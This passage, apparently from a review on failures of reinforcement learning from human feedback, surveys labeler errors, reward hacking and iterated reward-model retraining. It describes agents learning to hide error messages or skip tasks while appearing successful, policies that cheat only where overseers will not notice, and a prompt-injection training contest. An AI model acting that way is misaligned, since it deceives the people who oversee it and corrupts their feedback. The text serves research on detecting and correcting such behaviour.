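Random labeler errors average out quickly. Suppose a labeler always knows which of two answers is better but clicks the wrong button in 20% of comparisons. The better answer then wins 80% of the time, and the fitted reward gap is log 4, or about 1.4, in favor of the better answer. With 100 comparisons, the measured frequency will typically lie within about 4 percentage points of 80%, and with 10,000, within about 0.4 percentage points. If three such labelers err independently, their majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time.

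The preference for silent programs is a systematic error, so collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the 73% but doesn't reduce it. If three labelers with this preference vote, the majority picks the silent program 82% of the time, so voting increases the error.

A labeler who cannot tell two programs apart and guesses does less harm than one who is fooled. If the labeler picks each program equally often, both get the same score, and the policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model did. In the second round of the example, that was 90 honest programs to one silent one. But if cleaner formatting or a more confident tone makes the labeler pick the exploit slightly more often, the exploit scores higher, and a weak penalty magnifies its advantage.

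Errors that look random can also cause systematic bias, because a comparison records which output won but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example. Answers of type A are worth 1 point, and labelers always rate them correctly. Answers of type B are worth 10 points, but labelers recognize this in only 40% of cases and rate them at 0 in the rest. Type A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though the labelers' ratings of type B average 4.

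People also share errors because they share instructions, habits and tools. Casper and colleagues note that asking annotators to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them all to prefer evasive answers. If many annotators hand their work to the same chatbot, they share its mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that can arise even when labelers see everything correctly. Suppose a labeler compares a short route along a cliff with a longer, safer one. The short route is better for a perfect driver, so a labeler who overestimates the car's skill will prefer it. The car then learns to drive along the cliff and may fall off. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities.

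### Labelers who see only part of what happened

Many labeler errors come from missing information. For example, an AI agent may run dozens of commands while the labeler sees only a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze a labeler who sees some of the evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. They show that with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the policy whose visible results look best to this labeler. In the notation above, J is this apparent value.

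Their main theorem says that if this policy is not truly the best one, and the truly best one does not look best, at least one of two failures must occur. The proof is short. Let O be the average amount by which the labeler overestimates a policy's results, and U the average amount by which the labeler underestimates them. Then

apparent value − true value = O − U

The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its O − U must be larger, which requires a larger O, a smaller U, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in O that comes with a better appearance "deceptive inflation". They call a fall in U that comes with a loss of true value "overjustification", meaning that the policy puts effort into impressing the labeler that should have gone into the task. "Deceptive" here means that training systematically produces false beliefs; the policy need not intend to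 deceive. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

In one example, an agent is asked to install the software package NumPy. By default, a successful installation leaves an empty log and a failed one leaves an error message. The agent can also choose a detailed log, which proves success but is long and unpleasant to read, or skip the installation. If the labeler trusts that an empty log means success, the trained agent skips the installation, which is deceptive inflation. If the labeler is suspicious of empty logs, the agent produces the detailed log, which is overjustification. The best choice is to install with default settings, but no level of trust leads the agent to do so. Skipping always leaves an empty log, while a default installation sometimes leaves an error message, so skipping always looks better to the labeler than a default installation.

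Over repeated rounds of retraining, the labeler can become more suspicious. A labeler who discovers that an agent has been suppressing error messages can start to mark down every log with a suspicious gap, even without being able to tell which gaps conceal a failure. This can make a previously unrecognizable exploit recognizable. But too much suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. In a second example, the agent can try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and can hide any error message. When the installation rarely succeeds, the best choice is to leave it out. But leaving it out produces the same log as a hidden failure, so if the labeler is very suspicious, the trained agent attempts the installation openly to avoid being marked down. Lang and colleagues find that the errors would disappear on average if the labeler knew exactly how the policy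 behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic.

### Which limits belong to the method

Showing the labeler the full record would solve the problem in these examples, so Casper and colleagues class partial information as "tractable". Their survey sorts 23 problems with RLHF into 13 tractable ones, which could be addressed within RLHF using better methods, and 10 "fundamental" ones, which developers could overcome only by using a method that is no longer RLHF. The fundamental ones are as follows.

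- Feedback: people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well; people can be misled; good feedback is expensive, so developers must trade quality against cost; and richer kinds of feedback take more effort to collect.
- Reward model: a reward function represents even one person's values poorly; a single function cannot represent a diverse society; reward models can generalize badly even from correct labels; and optimizing an imperfect reward leads to exploits.
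- Policy: a policy can behave badly in new situations even if all its training rewards were correct; and optimal policies tend to seek power, because power is useful for most goals.

The survey by Casper and colleagues classifies the mismatch between old labels and new outputs, which iterated retraining addresses directly, as tractable, and the labeler's own limits as fundamental. This matches the division between reward-model error and labeler error, but the survey gives brief reasons and no proofs, and it calls the boundary soft. For example, it recommends giving labelers everything the policy could see, but also observes that a labeler with too little time or attention is in effect missing information. Giving labelers a complete record of a million steps would therefore move the problem of partial information from the tractable list to the fundamental one.

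The limit is fundamental, but it does not matter for every task. It does no harm as long as labelers can judge every output the policy is able to produce. It starts to matter when the policy improves enough to produce outputs that the labelers still cannot judge.

### Correcting the cheating that labelers discover

In the essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argues that corrections would teach a sufficiently capable policy to cheat only when labelers are unlikely to find out. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on human ratings, catches it cheating, and assigns a large negative reward to what it did. A policy that never cheats would avoid that penalty, but so would one that cheats selectively. The two behave identically wherever labelers would catch the cheating, so penalties there don't favor the honest policy. The selective policy scores higher overall because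 it also earns reward for cheating that labelers miss.

A small calculation shows why larger penalties do not solve this. Suppose that successful cheating gains G points, discovered cheating costs P points, and the chance of discovery is d. Cheating then pays on average when (1 − d) · G exceeds d · P, or

d < G / (G + P)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, cheating has a positive expected value when the chance of discovery is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. No finite penalty removes the incentive when the labeler has no chance of noticing.

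Part of this argument holds even for a policy that understands nothing about its labelers. In the example with three kinds of program, training amplified whatever scored well, so silent dropping survived. Cotra's stronger prediction requires a policy that can tell what labelers will notice. She expects this ability from models that understand their own training and the psychology of the people who rate them. Such a policy could apply one strategy, satisfying the labeler, to tasks on which nobody has yet seen it cheat. Correcting individual exploits would then leave the strategy in place and teach the policy more precisely what the labeler can and cannot detect.

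Cotra expects corrections to eliminate most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code by mistake. She also concludes that such training would probably end with AI systems seizing control from people, but this wider conclusion rests on further assumptions, including that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions. The narrower argument is still hard to test by counting discovered failures, because labelers find fewer exploits each round whether corrections make the policy honest or selective about its exploits.

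### Judging can be easier than producing

One reason for optimism is that people can often recognize good work that they could not do themselves. RLHF depends on this ability, which may let a labeler correctly judge the outputs of a more capable policy. In the *Appendices* to her essay on Cold Takes, Cotra agrees that this would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can be easy to check and decisive. She doubts that it extends to policy, economics or parts of biology, where even careful studies leave room for several conclusions and the most persuasive argument is not reliably correct.

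For the loop to end well, the outputs that training will favor must be easy to judge, which is a much stronger requirement than typical outputs being easy to judge. In the example, two programs drawn at random from the reference model include a silent one only 2% of the time. The labeler prefers the right program in all the other pairs whose programs differ in kind. This labeler is excellent by any ordinary measure, yet at β = 0.1 the final policy writes honest programs 0.4% of the time. Accuracy on old outputs is therefore a poor guide to the stable point. The labeler must not rate any bad kind of output above the good ones by enough to make up for its rarity.

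### The KL penalty limits the damage

If the labeler rates an exploit g points above honest answers, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest answers by exp(g/β). The exploit stays in the minority as long as it was more than exp(g/β) times rarer than honest answers under the reference model. For g = 1, that means about 7 times rarer at β = 0.5, but about 485 million times rarer at β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used. At such low values of β, the penalty protects only against exploits that the reference model almost never produces. A stronger penalty would protect against more exploits, but it would also hold back useful changes.

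*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether optimizing an imperfect score improves true quality depends on the distribution of the score's errors. The paper models the score as true quality plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, as in a normal distribution. If quality also has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model raises true quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the reference model and gaining no true quality. For example, if one output in a million is overrated by 10,000 points, a policy that raises the rate to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to its average score. Its KL divergence from the reference model is below 0.01, so the penalty barely increases.

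Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences that the larger model would score extremely highly. Producing the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13.

Labeler errors probably cannot reach 10,000 points either. Even a labeler who picks an exploit over an honest answer 999 times in 1,000 gives it a lead of only 6.9 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Independence is the condition that fails, because an unrecognizable exploit is by definition a bad output that the labeler overrates, so the error depends on the quality. The errors in the three-program example never exceed 2 points, yet optimization still fails. Kwa and colleagues think that independence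 does not hold in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked.

### Reward models may generalize past their labelers' mistakes

A reward model does not have to copy every mistake the labeler makes. It might learn a general idea of a good program from thousands of correct labels and apply it to cases the labeler would get wrong. This happened on a small scale in the second round of the example, where the reward model had seen no labels for silent programs and scored them at 1, which was closer to the truth than the labeler's 2.

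Iterated retraining then undid this advantage, because as the policy uses an exploit more often, more examples of it get labeled, and a flexible reward model will fit those labels. The advantage lasts only if something stops the reward model from fitting the labeler's mistakes even when it has many examples of them. This is most plausible when the mistakes follow no pattern, since a model of limited size may smooth them over. But a reward model can easily learn a shared preference for long answers, confident answers or flattery, because such a preference is a simple rule.

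Lang and colleagues show that knowing exactly what the labeler sees and believes, and correcting for it, does not fully remove this difficulty. In their CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Labels on that log depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each one is, so a reward model that wrongly scores suppression higher can still fit all the labels perfectly. In four small tests, correcting for the labeler's beliefs led to the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. When several reward functions fit the same labels, the outcome depends on which one the learning method happens to select.

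Some researchers expect that preference to be benign, because neural networks have often generalized better than theory predicted. For instance, networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new data, when they might have been expected only to memorize the examples. Others suggest that a model punished for cheating early in training, when it cheats clumsily, could acquire a lasting aversion to it, much as children learn not to steal. Cotra replies that generalizing well usually means continuing to do what earned a high reward. If deception keeps earning more than honesty, she expects training to wear down any early aversion. Both sides are predicting what neural networks will learn, and the mathematical results don't show which is right.

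Developers can sometimes correct the reward themselves instead of relying on generalization. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, which is a penalty for agreeing with the user. To apply it, developers must already know about the labelers' error and be able to detect the behavior that error rewards.

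## Experiments with a reliable simulated labeler

The convergence theorems assume conditions that language models do not meet, so only experiments can show how well retraining removes reward-model error in practice. Using a labeler that is right by definition rules out labeling errors as the cause if the policy still exploits the reward model after several rounds.

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. Their policy was an open language model with 410 million parameters, first trained on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the policy, labeled the data.

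Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each round, they collected labels on 1,000 pairs of answers and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds, but used only four for one configuration because they ran short of computing power.

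With the KL weight at 0.0001, the penalty for a KL divergence of 200 was only 0.02 points. Beyond about 200, the first-round policies collapsed and their average gold scores fell below zero.

Retraining helped a great deal. In the best configuration, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. But most configurations gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth. The size of the improvement depended on which labels were kept, how the reward models from different rounds were combined, and where the policy was restarted.

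### Which labels to keep

Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores from the second round on, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A constant-size sample drawn equally from every round did slightly better than the newest 1,000 comparisons alone, and covering every instruction in the sample hardly mattered. All three options avoided the collapse seen in the first round.

Part of the advantage of keeping the labels from every round may come from their quantity. By the fourth round, this provides 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have separated the effect of more labels from the effect of fresher ones. However, the reward models trained on only the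 newest labels did much better than the first one despite never having more than 1,000 comparisons, so labels on the policy's own recent outputs help even without an increase in their number.

This result is also milder than the theoretical example in which a policy trained on only the newest labels alternates between two exploits forever. This may be because a real policy's outputs vary, so each new batch of labels still contains some of the older exploits.

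Discarding old labels does more harm when the new ones cover only failures. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model toward answers the reward model misjudges, then adds correctly labeled comparisons to the training data. They tested only one round, so their results do not show what happens over several. On a dataset about harmful requests, they compared two ways of using the new comparisons.

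Before the correction, a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the human verdict on 68.8% of ordinary test pairs. Retraining it from scratch on the old and new comparisons together, about 9% of them new, left agreement at 67.0%. Continuing to train the existing model on only the new comparisons reduced agreement to 51.5%, and adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised that only to 52.3%. With 512 test pairs, the two-point drop could be chance, but 51.5% is no better than guessing. Retraining from scratch also made the reward model harder to mislead with padding, repetition and misspellings, though slightly easier to mislead with capital letters. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, even the newest labels covered ordinary answers to ordinary instructions, which may be why discarding the older labels did less harm.

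### Combining reward models from different rounds

Wolf and colleagues also tried to preserve the old corrections by combining the reward models, rather than keeping an ever-growing set of labels. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, averaged their parameters into a single model, or used the lowest score any of them gave.

With the small reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the newest reward model alone, and no combination did as well as keeping all the labels. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all the labels.

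The earlier example with the worthless exploits A and B helps explain why averaging can give disappointing results. Its first three reward models, each trained on only the newest labels, give scores of (1, 3, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 0), where each triple lists the scores for plain answers, A and B in that order. The policy in the third round then receives the following scores.

| Reward in round 3 | Plain | A | B | Policy produces |
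|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest reward model | 1 | 3 | 0 | A |
| Average of all three | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | A |
| Lowest of all three | 1 | 0 | 0 | plain answers |

Averaging the reward models' scores dilutes each correction, because some of the models were never trained on the exploit. Taking the lowest score keeps every correction, but it also keeps every score that is mistakenly low. A small reward model makes more of those mistakes, which fits the finding that taking the lowest score needed the larger reward model.

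### Where to restart the policy

The third choice, which policy to start each round from, made the difference between steady improvement and failure. Wolf and colleagues tried restarting from the original model, continuing from the latest policy, and averaging the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable.

Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. Those policies overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round, so the failure came from the starting point rather than the labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of variety. A policy that has trained for too long gives nearly the same answer every time, so further training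 has few better alternatives to reinforce. The KL penalty helps little because in these runs it measures the distance from the round's own starting point, which is already a bad policy.

Starting from the point in between gave slow but steady gains on average, though the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. This method worked better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that after more rounds it could match or outperform restarting from the original model.

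### What average scores miss

A reward model can match the gold model on average and still greatly overrate a few outputs. Those few matter most because training pushes the policy toward the outputs with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores.

They first rescaled each model's scores to an average of zero and a variance of one, since shifting or stretching all the scores does not change which policy is best. Then they computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for telling whether two samples come from the same distribution. If a and a′ are scores from the reward model, and b and b′ are scores from the gold model, then

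MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b)

where k measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar across the models as within each model, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a reward model scores 90 of 100 answers at 0 and the other ten at 10, while the gold model scores half of the answers at 0 and half at 2. Both averages are 1, so comparing them shows no problem. After rescaling, with k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), MMD² is about 0.28. It reflects the different shapes of the two distributions, including the ten very high scores that the policy would learn to produce answers to get.

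The MMD was low while the policy's outputs resembled those that the labeler had judged. It rose again in all four rounds as training moved the policy away from those outputs, and it rose fastest in the first round. So the reward model was accurate roughly where outputs were similar to the labeled ones. After four rounds, either the retraining loop had not yet reached a stable point, or it had reached one at which the reward model was too small to match the gold model. Larger reward models did better throughout, which suggests that size explains some of the remaining gap.

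A low MMD does not guarantee a good reward model, because the statistic does not depend on which answer received which score. A reward model that assigned the gold scores to the wrong answers would have an MMD of zero. In the final round, the reward models trained on only the newest labels had a consistently low MMD, yet their policies earned lower gold scores than the policies of reward models trained on all the labels.

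### When the reward model is too small

The loop can also get worse over time when the labels are correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulated a policy that chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality peaks sharply at a single location. The reward model was a tiny neural network with two layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five points labeled with their true quality, and the reward model trained on the latest 50 points, so its training data covered only the last ten rounds.

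The policy first moved toward the best point and then drifted away from it, especially when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality. The straight-line reward model for answer length failed because it was also too simple to do so. Larger reward models often improved the result substantially.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the drift to ordinary training, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's outputs will change it. If training accounted for this change, the policy would learn to avoid overrated outputs, because the next labels will remove their bonus. They approximate this by comparing two successive reward models. If an output's score has just fallen, it was probably overrated, so they deduct an extra amount from the policy's reward for it.

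The experiments also tested the remedy on a language model with a billion parameters, using another model of the same size as the labeler. A larger model then compared answers to 817 questions, with no indication of which policy wrote them. Against ordinary iterated retraining, the remedy won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that also consulted the labeler while choosing outputs won 440 and lost 256, but it used more of the labeler's judgments than ordinary retraining did. These comparisons show that ordinary retraining can be improved, but not that it got worse over time, so the evidence for the drift itself comes from the simulations.

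### Searching for exploits on purpose

In the standard loop, the labeler sees only the exploits that turn up during policy training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate policy to search for exploits by writing answers that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. Strong disagreement suggests that an answer is unlike the reward models' training data and that the high score is a mistake.

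Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation that treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the truth and used reward models of 8 billion parameters. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among answers from the search. For all 128 test prompts, the search found an answer that the target reward model scored above average and the gold model placed among the worst few percent. A policy trained too long against the reward model produced such an answer for only 1.3% of the prompts, because most of its answers were still decent apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

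Each failure becomes a new comparison, in which an above-average answer from the ordinary policy is marked as better than the answer from the search, without a labeler having to look at the pair. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran the search again on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer found failures.

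Policies trained against the corrected reward models stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps, although the best quality they reached rose only slightly. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 comparisons made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in what the search finds.

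The same lack of variety may help explain why the search so quickly stopped finding overrated answers. If most of the answers it finds are alike, a reward model can learn to reject them from a few examples. The search also depends on disagreement between reward models, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss answers that all the models overrate. In their simulated setting, the two reward models learned from the same labels and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the data. If the labels had favored long or flattering answers, both models would have learned to favor them too, and the search would have found no disagreement.

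When such a search fails, the reward model has become robust to that search. Another search might still succeed, such as one that uses a different second reward model, human testers, or a longer run of policy training. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading public reward models, of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, they also found that each had its own weaknesses and that the answers that fooled one mostly failed against the others.

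### Checking a correction before and during training

Developers often test a new reward model on a short run of policy training, and this can mislead them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, altered how much a reward model favored headers, lists and other features of an answer, and measured quality with two stronger reward models. They could forecast much of the policy's response before training it, from samples of the current policy's answers. A feature becomes more common roughly in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward:

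change in feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt and κ is a constant fitted to the data. If answers with more headers tend to be the ones whose score fell, headers will become rarer. The forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which it was consistent across starting policies.

The same method ranked the alterations by how far they would widen or narrow the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. This ranking was almost perfect over the first 30 steps of training (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the order of the artificial alterations had reversed, but genuine upgrades of the reward model had stayed in the same order. A correction that looks best after a short run may therefore be among the worst after a long one, so developers need to judge each round of retraining over the length of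 training they intend to use.

A reliable labeler can also check outputs while the policy trains. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with random audits, in which a stronger judge scores a fraction of the outputs and the policy is fined for overrated ones. With the expected fine held constant, frequent small fines improved quality, while rare large ones barely changed it. One likely reason is that training uses a limited number of samples, and when fines are rare, most samples include none. In the same experiments, sycophancy, which the reward model failed to detect but did not reward, persisted without growing. This fits the theoretical case of a labeler who cannot tell two kinds of output apart and therefore leaves their proportions unchanged.

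### What a gold model cannot show

Gold-model experiments define the labeler as correct, so they measure only how well a reward model learns to imitate that labeler. Ackermann and colleagues describe the setup as a small-scale version of what happens when a company trains a large reward model to imitate the still larger "reward model" in people's heads. This comparison is reasonable for tasks that people judge easily, but less so when a person checks a proof or program beyond their own ability. That person is less capable than the policy at the task, whereas the labeler used by Wolf and colleagues was far larger than the policy.

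A gold model is also a reward model, with its own exploits. If the policy found one, its gold score would rise, and this would look like progress in the experiment.

Bukharin and colleagues show that this is a practical concern. The 70-billion-parameter model that served as the truth in their simulated setting was also one of the three public reward models they attacked. Human judges considered the answer it preferred to be worse in 83% of the pairs they examined. Some of these answers were long, with nonsense in the middle. Llama 405B, a much larger language model, agreed with the human judges in only 24% of its own comparisons. Any experiment that treats the 70-billion-parameter model as the truth would count such answers as improvements.

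## Experiments that patch known exploits and train again

Once developers notice an exploit, they can collect examples of it, mark them as bad, and retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset, without waiting for ordinary labels to cover the exploit. The next round of policy training either improves the outputs or produces another exploit.

### Two predictions about patching

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that blocking exploits one at a time would take a long series of patches. His article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a system whose goal is human happiness. When it starts planning to give people heroin, its programmers add a large penalty for that. The system moves on to cocaine, then to new drugs that nobody has listed, then to paying people to administer heroin, and each time the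 programmers add another penalty. The features that made the first plan score highly usually make similar plans score highly too, so the best remaining plan tends to fall just outside what the latest penalty covers.

Yudkowsky expects this when a system searches for high-scoring options in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the neighboring options, and lacks a complete definition of what its designers value. Training a policy on open-ended writing fits that description. Retraining has one advantage over handwritten penalties, because a reward model might generalize from examples of heroin to other drugs. But Yudkowsky doubts that any human-made set of examples would cover enough of the possibilities. Paul, a commenter on the entry, agreed that a design based on such patches "looks totally doomed" and expected sensible developers to choose a different one.

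The opposing view is that exploits run out or become too hard to find. The loop ended this way in the earlier example with exploits A and B. Real reward models have many more exploits, but patching could succeed without removing all of them, because after enough corrections the policy may almost never produce the ones that remain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training against faulty graders, makes the related point that a systematic error is exploitable only if the policy can reach the outputs that trigger it. The counseling policy of Baldo and colleagues trained on 200 batches of 512 replies, or about 100,000 in total. If one reply in ten million contained some exploit, a run of that length would have about a 1% chance of producing it, unless training made it more common along the way.

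### Fifteen thousand comparisons aimed at known exploits

Baldo and colleagues tested retraining on the counseling task. They already had a list of 20 habits that the reward model rewarded but that made replies worse, such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, or lecturing on why a technique works. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from replies generated during training. In each comparison, the preferred reply showed none of these habits, and the rejected reply to the same prompt showed at least one. They added these to about 30,000 original comparisons, so a third of the new dataset targeted known exploits.

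The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test comparisons as the original, at 78.61% against 78.48%. Like the first policy, the one trained against the retrained model kept scoring higher, while its results on the counseling benchmark improved at first and then declined.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits of the retrained reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones. Their second list has 15 entries, including praising the patient's remark as "really useful" and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. Another new entry is replying with only a word or two, such as "Night." This is nearly the opposite of the padding on the first list, so it may be an overcorrection. But about six of the 15 closely resemble habits on the first list, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same name. The patch therefore seems to have left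 room for new exploits and not fully corrected some that it targeted.

This result favors Yudkowsky's prediction, but it is a limited test of iterated retraining. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on one task, and language models judged the quality of the replies. To label the new comparisons, a language model, rather than psychologists, checked the replies for the listed habits, and the preferred reply also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. The score requirement may have weakened the correction, because replies that the old reward model scored highly are more likely to contain exploits not yet on the list. Psychologists might have rejected some of those replies.

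### Penalties written during training

The list of habits came from Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues propose as an alternative to retraining. Every five steps of policy training, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It can then add one penalty to a list, in the form of a short description of a habit that the reward model favors and that makes replies worse. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and the policy's reward becomes

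reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties that apply

A penalty is removed from the list once sampled replies stop triggering it. All this happens while the policy trains, so developers do not have to refit the reward model or restart training.

Late in training, the policy with penalties averaged 3.84 on the counseling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6. The policy trained on the reward model alone averaged 3.39 late in training and 3.69 at its best. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other models that rated the same conversations found gaps at least as large. Avoiding the listed habits lowered the policy's average reward-model score only slightly, to 0.92 instead of 1.00. On the benchmark, the criterion for natural and unformulaic replies, which is close to what the penalties describe, improved most, by 1.14 points. The other four criteria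 improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

Dynalize also helped in a second task, writing short stories. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties raised the benchmark score late in training from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100.

Several rarer exploits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. By then, the counseling replies showed fewer than two of the listed exploits on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

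Dynalize still depends on something recognizing the exploit, and it uses GLM 5.2 for this instead of a labeler. Each sample contains two replies to each of 16 prompts, and a habit can be caught only if it appears in replies to at least two of those prompts. If 2% of replies have the habit, a sample meets this condition about 13% of the time, so at least one of the 40 samples in a full run almost certainly will. If 0.1% of replies have it, the chance over the whole run is only about 2%. GLM 5.2 must then also classify the habit as a flaw. A counseling reply that GLM 5.2 rates as wise but that would harm the patient will never be penalized, however common such replies become.

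More detailed records of the training run would not solve this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that prompts, outputs, scores and even the policy's internal parameters cannot reveal which highly scored answers are wrong. Training responds only to the scores, so the records would look the same whichever of those answers were correct. Finding the wrong answers therefore requires outside judgment. If that judgment comes from a model that changes along with the policy, the two can adapt to each other while independent measures of performance stagnate or decline, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

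### Go, where the rules provide perfect labels

In the counseling experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from faulty labels. The board game Go removes that uncertainty, because its rules determine who won. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet the adversary won 97% of their games. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo had wrongly treated as safe. People can easily teach a novice to avoid this trap.

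KataGo's neural network corresponds to the reward model because it estimates how good a position is. The adversary corresponds to the policy because its training searches for positions that the network misjudges.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary, with 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, so the loop did not alternate between old exploits as in the example with A and B.

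But adversaries could still exploit the final KataGo. The ninth adversary, trained against this version, won 42% of its games even when KataGo made 65,536 search steps before each move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary, starting from an early version of the original attacker and without using KataGo's intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 search steps per move, though about 64 are enough for superhuman play. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo.

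Nearly all of these attacks used rings again. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo had learned to handle the particular rings in its training data without learning the general rule. KataGo's developer also made patches by hand, adding ring positions to the official training data starting in December 2022 and examples from two newer attacks in February 2024. Another adversary still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024.

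These results are worse than Yudkowsky predicted in one respect. He wrote in his entry that chess programs avoid the problem of endless patches because the rules completely define a win. The rules of Go do too, and every training game had a correct result. The errors came from the network's learned estimates, which fit the games it was trained on but failed on slightly different ones. So repeated retraining can keep running into new exploits even when the labels contain no errors.

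Tseng and colleagues found that the final defended version of KataGo was harder to attack than the original when it searched deeply. Go is also a severe test, because an adversary can play a huge number of games against an opponent that has stopped learning, and no KL penalty keeps the adversary close to normal play.

Defenders did better in *GPT-Red* (2026), a later contest between language models. One model learns to plant malicious instructions in text that another model will read, and the other learns to resist them. The defender's resistance on separate tests rose almost steadily during training. The attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied. The defender's improvement supports the view that exploits become harder to find, although steady progress on a set of tests is a lower standard than withstanding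 a new attacker.

### Judges that accept empty answers

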